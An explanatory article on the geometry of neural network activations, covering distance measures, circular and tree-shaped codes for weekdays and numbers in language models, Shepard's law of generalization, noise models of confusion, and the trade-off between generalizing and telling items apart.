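# The geometry of neural network activations: how similar codes are arranged, confused and tested

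## Activations as codes, and the formats they can take

At each stage of its computation, a neural network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the points for different inputs can be close together or far apart. In several language models, the points for Monday to Sunday form a rough circle in calendar order, though no engineer designed this arrangement. Researchers who study the geometry of activations try to work out what the distances reflect, where the arrangement comes from, and whether the network's output depends on it. Psychologists have pictured concepts as points in a mental space since at least the early 1960s, and neuroscientists treat the firing of a population of brain cells in much the same way. People who study artificial networks have a large advantage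 over both groups because they can read every number exactly and overwrite it.

### From text to points

A language model takes in text and puts out a probability for every possible next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, which are common words or fragments of words; "Tuesday" is a single token in many models. For each token the model looks up a starting list of numbers, the token's embedding, and that list then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the list at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the list. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on, so that after layer $\ell$, in the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives,

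$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another through what they add to the stream, which does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary.

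An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position while the network processes one input. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the length of this list as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Gaperon, the model analyzed in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. The code for an item, such as "Tuesday" or "the second person mentioned", is the activation, or part of an activation, that represents it.

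Some individual neurons can be read on their own, with one standing for "Tuesday", say, and another for "dog", but many can't, as Bau (2024) notes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. The residual stream gives another reason to look at the whole point rather than at single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that you could rotate the entire space, along with every weight matrix that touches it, and get exactly the same behaviour. The rotation would change every coordinate but keep the distances and angles between points.

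### Distance, angle and the table of distances

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, extended to many dimensions. For activations $x$ and $y$,

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, seen from the origin:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two activations is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so doubling an activation doesn't change its cosine with any other.

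Zero is a poor baseline for cosine similarity in real models. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but Luisto found that the average cosine between all pairs of token embeddings was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT, a small model of another family. A cosine of 0.3 between two words may therefore be little evidence that they are related.

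The similarity structure of a set of items is the full table of distances between each pair. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), a review of the idea in neuroscience, defines the geometry of a neural code by this table. Seven items have 21 pairwise distances, and rotating the space does not change them.

Distances between activations depend on how the space is scaled, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that plain Euclidean distance is the right measure. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through its own weight matrix, so, leaving aside a normalisation step, one could stretch the stream along some direction and undo the stretch in the matrices. This would change the distances without changing any output. Bau describes an alternative from Park, Choe and Veitch, which rescales the space using the spread of the model's output vectors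 so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For noisy brain recordings, Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend rescaling by the noise, so that distance tracks how well an observer could tell two items apart.

The activation for "Tuesday" also differs from sentence to sentence, so researchers have to choose which point to measure from. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected weekday activations from web text in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. Activations for the same day scattered around their average by 0.65 of the weekday circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. When they put all seven day names into each excerpt in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together without changing their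 arrangement. Researchers therefore tend to compare activations averaged over many sentences, or activations from sentences that differ in one word.

### Content and format

The content of a code is what someone could recover from it, and its format is how it carries that content. Codes with the same content can have quite different tables of distances.

Kriegeskorte and Wei give the example of brain cells that respond to the tilt of an edge. If each cell responds to a narrow range of tilts, two edges 30 degrees apart may excite entirely separate cells, just as two edges 90 degrees apart do, so the activity patterns in both pairs are equally far apart. If each cell responds to a wider range, edges 30 degrees apart excite overlapping sets of cells and their patterns are close together, while the patterns for edges 90 degrees apart remain far apart. They call the narrow version a "splitter"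 code and the wide one a "lumper", and an observer could work out the tilt from either.

The distinction between content and format is easy to lose because the most common tool, the probe, detects content. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one property from activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers through a network with random, untrained weights. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about a hundred units wide, and it did just as well on a trained network. The probe scores did not reveal that the two networks arranged their activations differently. The trained network, which had a penalty on large weights, laid its points out on a flat plane. The random network bent them into a saddle, and the two numbers accounted for only about a fifth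 of the variation in its activations.

### The main formats

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that no accepted theory predicts how language models organise meaning. But a few formats recur, or serve as the standard against which researchers compare their findings.

The simplest format gives each item its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Using one neuron per item would produce this format automatically. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) suggest dog breeds as a natural case in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. This format limits how many items can be stored, because a space of 768 dimensions holds only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Many more fit if the directions can overlap a little. Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions can fit if every pair is within about six degrees of perpendicular. Storing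 more features than there are dimensions by allowing some overlap is called superposition.

A single direction can also represent an amount by the length of the code along it. Bau gives the example of a feature for dogs' heads in photographs, which is zero for most pictures and grows with the number of dogs. Two nonzero codes of this kind differ only in length, so their cosine similarity is 1 whatever the amounts.

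Graded properties such as latitude or birth year need a position along a line, which may be straight or curved. On a straight line, distance grows with the difference in value, but on a curve it may not. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that if each neuron responds to a band of values and responses fade at both ends of the scale, the ends of the curve bend back towards each other, so the codes for the smallest and largest values are relatively close. A smooth curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold.

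For things that repeat, the obvious curve is a circle. Item $t$ in a cycle of $b$ gets the two coordinates

$$\left[\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\right].$$

Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months arranged in circular order inside the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Another direction, which they call "intensity", set the radius, so the shape is closer to a cone. Seven points can lie on a circle without the positions between them having any meaning, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday codes behave as seven discrete states that happen to lie in a ring.

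Language models seem to represent a number with one circle per digit position. Levy and Geva (2024) report this for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, with the circles in perpendicular planes. They contrast closeness in "digit space" with closeness in value. For example, if the circles have radius 1, 199 is closer to 299 than to 200. It lies 0.618 from 299, which is one step away on a single circle, and 1.070 from 200, which is one step away on all three circles because 9 and 0 are neighbours on a circle.

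A repeating pattern alone isn't enough for a usable code, though. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, and an LSTM, an older design, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger pattern repeating every ten, but a probe could read the last digit from them no better than chance. Embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

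The last format is a tree. Suppose "dog" is the sum of a direction for animals and a direction of its own, "cat" is built the same way, and "hammer" is the sum of a direction for tools and a direction of its own. If all these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, dog and cat are 1.414 apart, while dog and hammer are 2 apart. Distance therefore reflects how far up the tree two concepts first share a branch. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work that recovered such trees from language models' predictions about emotions, with more complex trees in larger models.

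### The week in three formats

The seven weekdays are small enough to work through in full. Give each day its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and every pair lies $\sqrt{2}$ apart:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Tue | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Wed | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
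| Thu | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Fri | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Sat | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |
| Sun | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 |

Put them instead at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Days $k$ steps apart are then $2\sin(\pi k/7)$ apart:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
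|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 0 | 0.868 | 1.564 | 1.950 | 1.950 | 1.564 | 0.868 |
| Tue | 0.868 | 0 | 0.868 | 1.564 | 1.950 | 1.950 | 1.564 |
| Wed | 1.564 | 0.868 | 0 | 0.868 | 1.564 | 1.950 | 1.950 |
| Thu | 1.950 | 1.564 | 0.868 | 0 | 0.868 | 1.564 | 1.950 |
| Fri | 1.950 | 1.950 | 1.564 | 0.868 | 0 | 0.868 | 1.564 |
| Sat | 1.564 | 1.950 | 1.950 | 1.564 | 0.868 | 0 | 0.868 |
| Sun | 0.868 | 1.564 | 1.950 | 1.950 | 1.564 | 0.868 | 0 |

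Or line them up from Monday to Sunday, one unit apart:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Tue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Thu | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fri | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sat | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sun | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formats carry the same content, since each has a distinct point for every day. Suppose a random nudge moves a code, and the rest of the network treats the result as whichever day lies nearest. With perpendicular directions, all six wrong answers are equally likely, so Tuesday turns into Saturday as often as into Wednesday. On the circle, most errors give the day before or after, and Sunday and Monday are confused as often as any other neighbours. On the line, most errors also give a neighbouring day, but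 Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends, so they have only one neighbour each and are the pair least likely to be confused.

Only the pattern within each table matters here, because the overall scale is arbitrary. For example, shrinking the line to the width of the circle would put neighbouring days 0.333 apart. The choice of measure matters too. On the circle, the cosine similarities are 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901 for days one, two and three steps apart, which preserves the order. If the line runs out from the origin, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, every pair of days has a cosine of exactly 1, so cosine similarity cannot distinguish the days.

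Measured codes for the days of the week come close to the circular table. Gupta and colleagues found a spacing of 0.90 radii between neighbouring days, where the ideal is 0.868. In a separate set of prompts, the angle from one day to the next ranged from 44 to 60 degrees, compared with 51.4 degrees on a perfectly even circle.

### Three questions for the evidence

Testing whether the distance between codes reflects how similar their contents are requires a standard of similarity. The calendar provides one for weekdays, but researchers have to choose one for emotions or professions, and the result may depend on their choice.

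If a model tends to confuse codes that are close together, the three weekday formats should lead to different errors, so counting the model's actual mistakes can provide evidence for one format over another. This evidence isn't always conclusive, because a model may also err for reasons unrelated to the distance between codes, such as how often each answer appears in its training text.

The network may not use the arrangement. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have the weekday circle, but when Engels and colleagues gave them 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 got 8 right, about what guessing would give, and Mistral 7B got 31. To show that a network uses the arrangement, researchers have to interfere with the network while it runs. A patch replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, so any change in the output must come from the replacement.

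## Theory: why nearby codes are confused

The link between nearness and mistakes comes from experiments on people and animals. In an identification experiment, someone learns a separate response for each of a small set of items, such as a key to press for each of ten tones, and the experimenter counts how often one item draws the response that belongs to another. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, proposed that the probability of carrying a response over from one item to another depends on the distance between them in a "psychological space", and that it falls roughly exponentially:

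$$g(d) \approx e^{-\mu d}.$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how fast the curve falls. If a step of some length halves the probability, a second step of the same length halves it again.

Distance in this space need not follow any physical scale. Shepard (2001) points out in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* that red and violet look more alike than either does to green, although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible range. Confusions between colours would break the law if plotted against wavelength, but they fit it much better if the hues are arranged in a circle.

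### Where the exponential comes from

Shepard's explanation starts with an animal that has learned something about a single object. Suppose it eats a berry and falls ill. Harmful berries occupy some region of the space, and this berry lies inside it, but the animal doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges are. A second berry is harmful if it lies in the same region.

In one dimension the calculation is short. A region of length $u$ that covers the first berry also covers one at distance $d$ with probability $1 - d/u$, or zero if $d$ is greater than $u$. Assume that lengths follow an exponential distribution, which is the least committal choice for someone who knows only their average. Long regions are more likely to cover the first berry in the first place, so each length also gets a weight proportional to $u$. Then

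$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \mu^2 u\, e^{-\mu u}\left(1 - \frac{d}{u}\right) du = e^{-\mu d}.$$

*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, by Shepard and Kannappan, reports that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve. They also built the theory into a small network with 20 input units, one for each value on a scale, and hidden units that covered wider and wider ranges of inputs. After the network was trained on one input, its response to the others fell exponentially with their distance from that input. This shows that a network can implement the theory, but it is weak evidence about networks in general, because Shepard and Kannappan set the connections to weaken exponentially as the ranges widened.

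In a further simulation, which is more relevant to trained networks, the input connections also learned. The network learned ten responses in succession, all with the same boundary between right and wrong inputs. When it then learned a new response, that response dropped more sharply at the old boundary, because training had in effect stretched the space there.

Sims offers a rival derivation of the same curve in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, starting from the principle that perception should use its limited capacity efficiently. Shepard's own argument covers only generalization from one known item to one new item, as *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* notes.

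Generalizing is also different from confusing. The animal that refuses the second berry may see that it is a different berry. Chater and Vitányi (2003) observe in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that the theoretical arguments for the law are about inference from past cases to new ones, whereas the law's core content is about confusion.

### Recovering distances from mistakes

Shepard had no direct way to measure psychological distance, so he worked backwards from the mistakes. The raw material is a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each response to each item. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of giving item $j$'s response to item $i$, the formula

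$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}}$$

turns the table into one similarity score per pair. The next step keeps only the ranking of the pairs, from most to least similar. A procedure called non-metric multidimensional scaling then moves points around in a space of a few dimensions until the order of their distances matches that ranking as closely as possible. Finally, one plots the original scores against the distances.

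This is partly circular, because the distances come from the same confusions that the law is supposed to predict. It is therefore no discovery that confusion falls as distance grows. But the procedure uses only the ranking of the scores, so it does not determine the shape of the fall. Any change to the scores that kept their order would produce the same map, and most such changes would turn an exponential into some other curve. The map is also hard to fit, because twenty items have 190 pairwise distances and a flat map has only 40 coordinates with which to put them in order.

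*Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) argues that explaining the exponential requires no psychology. A sensible scale of perceived difference, like a temperature scale, should work equally well if we add a constant to every reading. Frank formalizes this by requiring that a shift of $\alpha$ only multiply the probabilities by a constant, $f(x+\alpha) = \kappa_\alpha f(x)$, and the exponential is the curve that satisfies this. Frank also proves that an exponential curve implies such a scale, so the two statements are equivalent. Whether distances on a map with few dimensions form such a scale therefore remains an empirical question.

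The evidence for the exponential is good but mixed. Chater and Vitányi list examples that fit it, including confusions between speech sounds, between circles of different sizes, and between hues, in pigeons as well as people. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same pattern in bees judging their distance and direction from a landmark. But Chater and Vitányi also cite many identification experiments in which confusion follows a Gaussian curve, $e^{-d^2}$. They suggest that the Gaussian appears when the items are hard to tell apart by eye or ear, and the exponential when they are not. They also point to asymmetric confusions, which distance alone cannot explain because it is the same in both directions. For example, people tend to remember an irregular street plan as a grid of right angles, but seldom the reverse.

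Most of these experiments used a handful of simple items. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 human judgments. About a third were existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. For the rest, 2,406 people in the United States rated how likely the animal in one picture was to have a made-up enzyme if the animal in the other had it. Marjieh and colleagues placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space and compared four curves relating distance to the ratings.

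The exponential accounted for 85% of the variation in similarity between animals, and a straight line for 78%. For fruits the figures were 58% and 44%. The exponential's advantage was much smaller for the enzyme question, at 52% against 50% for animals and 20% against 18% for vegetables. Those vegetable ratings were very noisy, with two random halves correlating at only 0.19. A quadratic curve did almost as well as the exponential throughout, and also reached 85% for animal similarity. The data are therefore better evidence for a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out than for the exponential in particular. The circularity also remains, since the distances came from the same ratings, and the data concern judged similarity and inference, not cases in which people mistook one picture for another.

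### A noise model for codes

An older account of confusion is more mechanical and easier to apply to a network. Ennis, Palen and Mullen (1988) describe how Hefner, in 1958, extended the psychologist Louis Thurstone's ideas to several dimensions. In his model, each time an item appears, its code is a random point around a fixed centre, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. A trained network normally computes the same activation whenever it gets the same input, so "noise" there has to mean whatever moves an item's code away from its usual position, such as the surrounding text or other features whose directions overlap with it.

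Take two codes, A and B, a distance $d$ apart, and let the noise have standard deviation $s$ in every direction. Call the part of the network that uses the code its reader, and suppose that the reader treats each activation as whichever code lies nearest. The points equally far from A and B form a flat boundary halfway between them, at a distance $d/2$ from A. Noise parallel to this boundary can't carry the activation across it, however large the noise is or however many dimensions it has. Only the noise along the line from A to B matters, and that is a single normal variable. The reader therefore takes A for B with probability

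$$P(A \to B) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With $s = 0.4$, the weekday circle of radius 1 and the perpendicular weekday codes of length 1 give these results:

| Days apart | Distance on the circle | Chance of a mistake | Distance if perpendicular | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 14% | 1.414 | 4% |
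| 2 | 1.564 | 2.5% | 1.414 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.950 | 0.7% | 1.414 | 4% |

The numbers are illustrative, and 0.4 was not measured in any model. Each figure is for a choice between only two days. If the reader chooses among all seven, it gets Tuesday wrong about 28% of the time on the circle, and about 96% of those mistakes are Monday or Wednesday. With perpendicular codes, it gets Tuesday wrong about 15% of the time, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other six days. A larger circle would lower the first error rate, so the two rates matter less than which days the reader confuses.

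The amount of noise affects the pattern of errors as well as their total. If $s$ doubles to 0.8, the two-way figure rises to 29% for neighbours on the circle and to 11% for days three apart, so the ratio between them falls from about 19 to less than three. With enough noise, a circle can therefore produce errors that look much like those from perpendicular codes, particularly in a small sample.

The noise model doesn't reproduce Shepard's exponential exactly. An exponential that matched the circle's first two figures would give about 1.0% for the third, but the noise model gives 0.7%. The gap widens with distance because the normal distribution has thin tails. This fits Chater and Vitányi's suggestion that Gaussian-looking data arise when perceptual noise limits performance.

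### Unequal noise and partial readers

The formula requires noise that is equally large in every direction. Suppose instead that the weekday circle lies on a page, with Monday and Tuesday side by side at the top and the days running clockwise, and that the noise has size 0.8 across the page and 0.2 up and down it. Wednesday and Sunday, three days apart, also lie side by side, and the nearest-code reader mistakes one for the other 11% of the time. Thursday lies almost directly below Wednesday, so the reader confuses those two only 5% of the time, even though they are closer together than Wednesday and Sunday.

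The rescaling by noise that Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend gives the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_\Sigma(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance, a table of how strongly the noise varies along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The best possible reader of the code then errs with probability $\Phi(-d_\Sigma/2)$. This formula still requires the noise to be bell-shaped and the same for every item. Kriegeskorte and Wei say the problem is unresolved in the general case, where the noise has another shape and changes from item to item.

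A network's reader may also discard some of the differences between codes. Each later layer multiplies the activation by its own weights, which can shrink some directions to zero. Tuesday and Friday are 1.950 apart on the circle but only 0.434 apart from left to right. If the noise is again equal at 0.4 and the reader receives only the left-to-right position, the chance of confusing them rises from 0.7% to 29%. Two codes that differ only along directions the reader discards have identical effects on the output, however far apart they are.

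Context can cause similar mistakes. The shared shift that Gupta and colleagues found in the weekday activations would cause errors if the reader compares each activation with seven fixed points, but not if it first subtracts the shift. Predicting mistakes therefore requires knowing the noise and how the reader works, as well as the distances between codes. For most language models, researchers have only the distances.

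### Fisher information and the shape of the whole

Neuroscientists often summarise how well a code separates nearby values with a quantity called Fisher information. Let $f(\theta)$ be the code for a graded property $\theta$, such as the tilt of an edge. As $\theta$ changes, the code moves along a curve. For equal Gaussian noise of size $s$, the Fisher information is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{s^2}\left\|\frac{df}{d\theta}\right\|^2,$$

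the squared speed of the code along the curve, in units of the noise. Where the code moves quickly, a small change in the property produces a large change in the activation, and an observer can detect it. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the limit as $\delta(\theta) \ge C/\sqrt{J(\theta)}$, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that an observer can reliably notice and $C$ depends on what counts as reliable.

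If the total length of the curve is fixed, an efficient code gives each value a stretch of it in proportion to how often that value occurs. The smallest noticeable difference is then inversely proportional to frequency, so observers should be most precise about the values they meet most often.

But Fisher information describes only the immediate neighbourhood of each value. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with 30 evenly spaced values along a line of fixed length. They bend the line into an arc, then fold it back on itself like a hairpin. The steps between successive values stay the same, and so does the Fisher information at every point. But in the hairpin, values from opposite ends of the scale lie side by side, so noise can cause one to be mistaken for the other. An observer therefore learns less about the value overall, especially when the noise is high.

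For separate items, the counterpart of Fisher information is the squared distance between neighbours, which covers seven of the 21 distances on the weekday circle. If the circle is cut between Sunday and Monday and straightened, with the remaining steps kept at 0.868, the other six neighbouring pairs are exactly as easy to tell apart as before. But with noise of 0.4, the chance of mistaking Monday for Thursday drops from 0.7% to about 0.06%, and for Sunday from 14% to practically zero. Two networks could therefore perform identically on fine distinctions while arranging the whole set quite differently.

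Making a code better at representing broad similarities can also make it worse at fine distinctions. When Kriegeskorte and Wei double the range of tilts each brain cell responds to, the Fisher information halves, so the code gets worse at separating nearly identical tilts. But the distance between the responses to two tilts keeps growing over a wider range of tilt differences.

### Generalizing and telling items apart

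Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, turn this tension into an exact calculation. They consider two tasks. In the similarity task, a system receives two items and a third called the probe, and has to pick the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the items, and the system has to pick that one. In both, it chooses item $i$ with probability

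$$\frac{g(x_i, p)}{\sum_k g(x_k, p)},$$

where $g$ is the similarity between an item and the probe $p$.

If the system could calculate similarity with perfect precision, the two tasks would not conflict. Making an exponential similarity curve steeper would bring both tasks towards perfect scores, because even a tiny similarity to the closer item would be far larger than the similarity to the other. Nurisso and colleagues assume that the system loses precision beyond some distance $\varepsilon$. In their simplest version, similarity is 1 within that distance and a constant noise level $\Delta$ beyond it. They call $\varepsilon$ the resolution, although a larger $\varepsilon$ means a coarser code.

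Let $b$ be the average share of all items that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a given one, and set $\Delta$ to zero. In the similarity task, both items fall outside the probe's range with probability $(1-b)^2$ and both fall inside it with probability $b^2$. Either way the system has to guess. With probability $2b(1-b)$ exactly one falls inside, and the system chooses correctly. In the identification task it guesses only if the other item falls within range. When every item has the same share of the space around it, the chances of success are

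$$p_S = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2, \qquad p_I = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

| Share of items within range, $b$ | Similarity task | Identification task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Up to $b = 0.5$, making a code coarser raises its similarity score and lowers its identification score. Beyond that point, it lowers both. If crowding varies from place to place, $p_S$ falls further, by the variance of $b$. It is also lower for codes arranged on a line than on a circle, because a line has ends. Noise lowers both scores. At $b = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, each falls from 75% to about 70%.

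The cost grows when a system has to keep several items apart at once. With $n$ items, the chance of correct identification is

$$p_I^{(n)} = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb},$$

which approaches $1/(nb)$ as $n$ grows. At $b = 0.5$ it is 75% for two items, 47% for four and 20% for ten. Nurisso and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why people, and models that handle both images and text, do badly when they have to keep track of many objects.

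The cleanest test used a tiny network that compressed 50 items into 10 dimensions and reconstructed them. When trained only to reproduce its input, the network spread the items out as close to perpendicular as it could. Identification improved steadily, but similarity judgments did not. When trained to judge similarity on a circle, the network learned its own range, beyond which items got negative inner products that its last step set to zero. Both scores rose until they reached the theoretical limit. After that, the range shrank, and identification improved while similarity judgments got worse.

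The learned similarity did not have the assumed shape, however. It fell in a straight line with distance instead of dropping all at once. Nurisso and colleagues worked out the formulas for that case,

$$p_S = \tfrac12 + b - 0.807\,b^2, \qquad p_I = 1 - 0.307\,b,$$

and these fitted the training runs well. They are also more forgiving, since both scores are about 81% at the best setting for similarity, compared with 75% before. The paper calls its trade-off curve universal because it is the same for any evenly populated space. It still depends on how similarity fades with distance, which researchers would have to measure separately in each network.

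The tests on larger networks are less direct. Nurisso and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on photographs of birds, training it both to name the species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative. Giving relatedness more weight in training made the network better at judging relatedness and worse at naming species. The theory predicts this trade-off, but so would almost any account in which the two goals compete during training.

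They also asked three small language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. Accuracy fell when that year was far from both birth years, and from the answers they estimated a range of about 70 to 80 years. An exponential similarity with no limit on precision would not produce this fall, so the result counts against it. But a model that judged distances by their ratio would also show the fall, because two large distances that differ by 40 years are nearly equal in proportion. The estimate comes from the models' answers, not their activations, so it can't separate the two explanations.

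The theory also leaves out codes that a network builds by combining simpler parts, such as the number codes that Levy and Geva found, which have a separate circle for each digit.

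## Circles, curves and trees in language models, and their origin in text

None of this theory predicts which arrangement a language model will learn. Researchers found the first arrangements by searching for them, and have since traced several to how often words appear near one another in text.

### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle through a general search. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

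Two unrelated properties plotted together also fill a plane, as do on-off features that never occur at the same time. Engels and colleagues therefore scored each group on how well either description fitted it. Neither fits a circle, because its two coordinates constrain each other however the axes are turned. When one is at its maximum, the other is zero. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, ranked by how poorly the two descriptions fitted, the three circles came 9th, 28th and 15th. These ranks are decent evidence that each circle is a single unit, although another way of combining the scores dropped one of them to 105th. Engels and colleagues also say they don't know why they found so few interpretable shapes.

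They then looked for points between the days on the circle. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the code for Monday a little towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B when they gave explicit clock times, but it was 6.3 degrees at most, about an eighth of the average step between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the codes about as far. The codes did differ by hour, but 99.8% of that variation lay outside the plane of the circle.

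Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the fitted radius, while the angle to the nearest day barely changed.

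### Distance along a curve

Years and dates have many more values than weekdays, so they are better cases for testing whether a continuous curve matches a concept. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every two. For the twentieth century, the values are the years from 1900 to 1999, and the distance is the number of years between them. For dates, the values form a loop, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. A tree of categories is also a metric space, with distance counted along the branches.

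Modell and colleagues scale each code to length 1 and make two assumptions. The first is that values and codes match one to one and continuously. A line of values then produces an unbroken curve and a loop produces a loop, but the curve may bend and stretch in any way. The second assumption concerns distance. For values $z$ and $z'$ that are close together, the cosine similarity of their codes $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$ depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, and falls as $d$ grows:

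$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\!\left(d(z,z')^2\right), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

From these assumptions they prove that length along the manifold is proportional to length in the concept. If $\eta$ is a path through the values and $\gamma$ is the matching path through the codes, then

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\eta).$$

Two codes of length 1 with cosine $c$ are a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. A tiny step $\delta$ in the concept gives a cosine of about $1 + g'(0)\delta^2$, so the codes are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,\delta$ apart. A path is a chain of tiny steps, and the same constant multiplies each one, so the path's length is proportional to the distance travelled in the concept.

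The theorem holds however much the curve bends, because the second assumption covers only nearby values. Straight-line distance between far-apart codes can therefore be misleading even though distance along the curve is accurate. If the seven weekday codes are separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, the theorem doesn't apply to them, because no continuous path connects them.

Modell and colleagues tested whether the GPT-2 activations for years, which Engels and colleagues had isolated, follow calendar order. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and ranked the activations by the length of the shortest route along these links from the average code for 1900. The ranking matched calendar order almost perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

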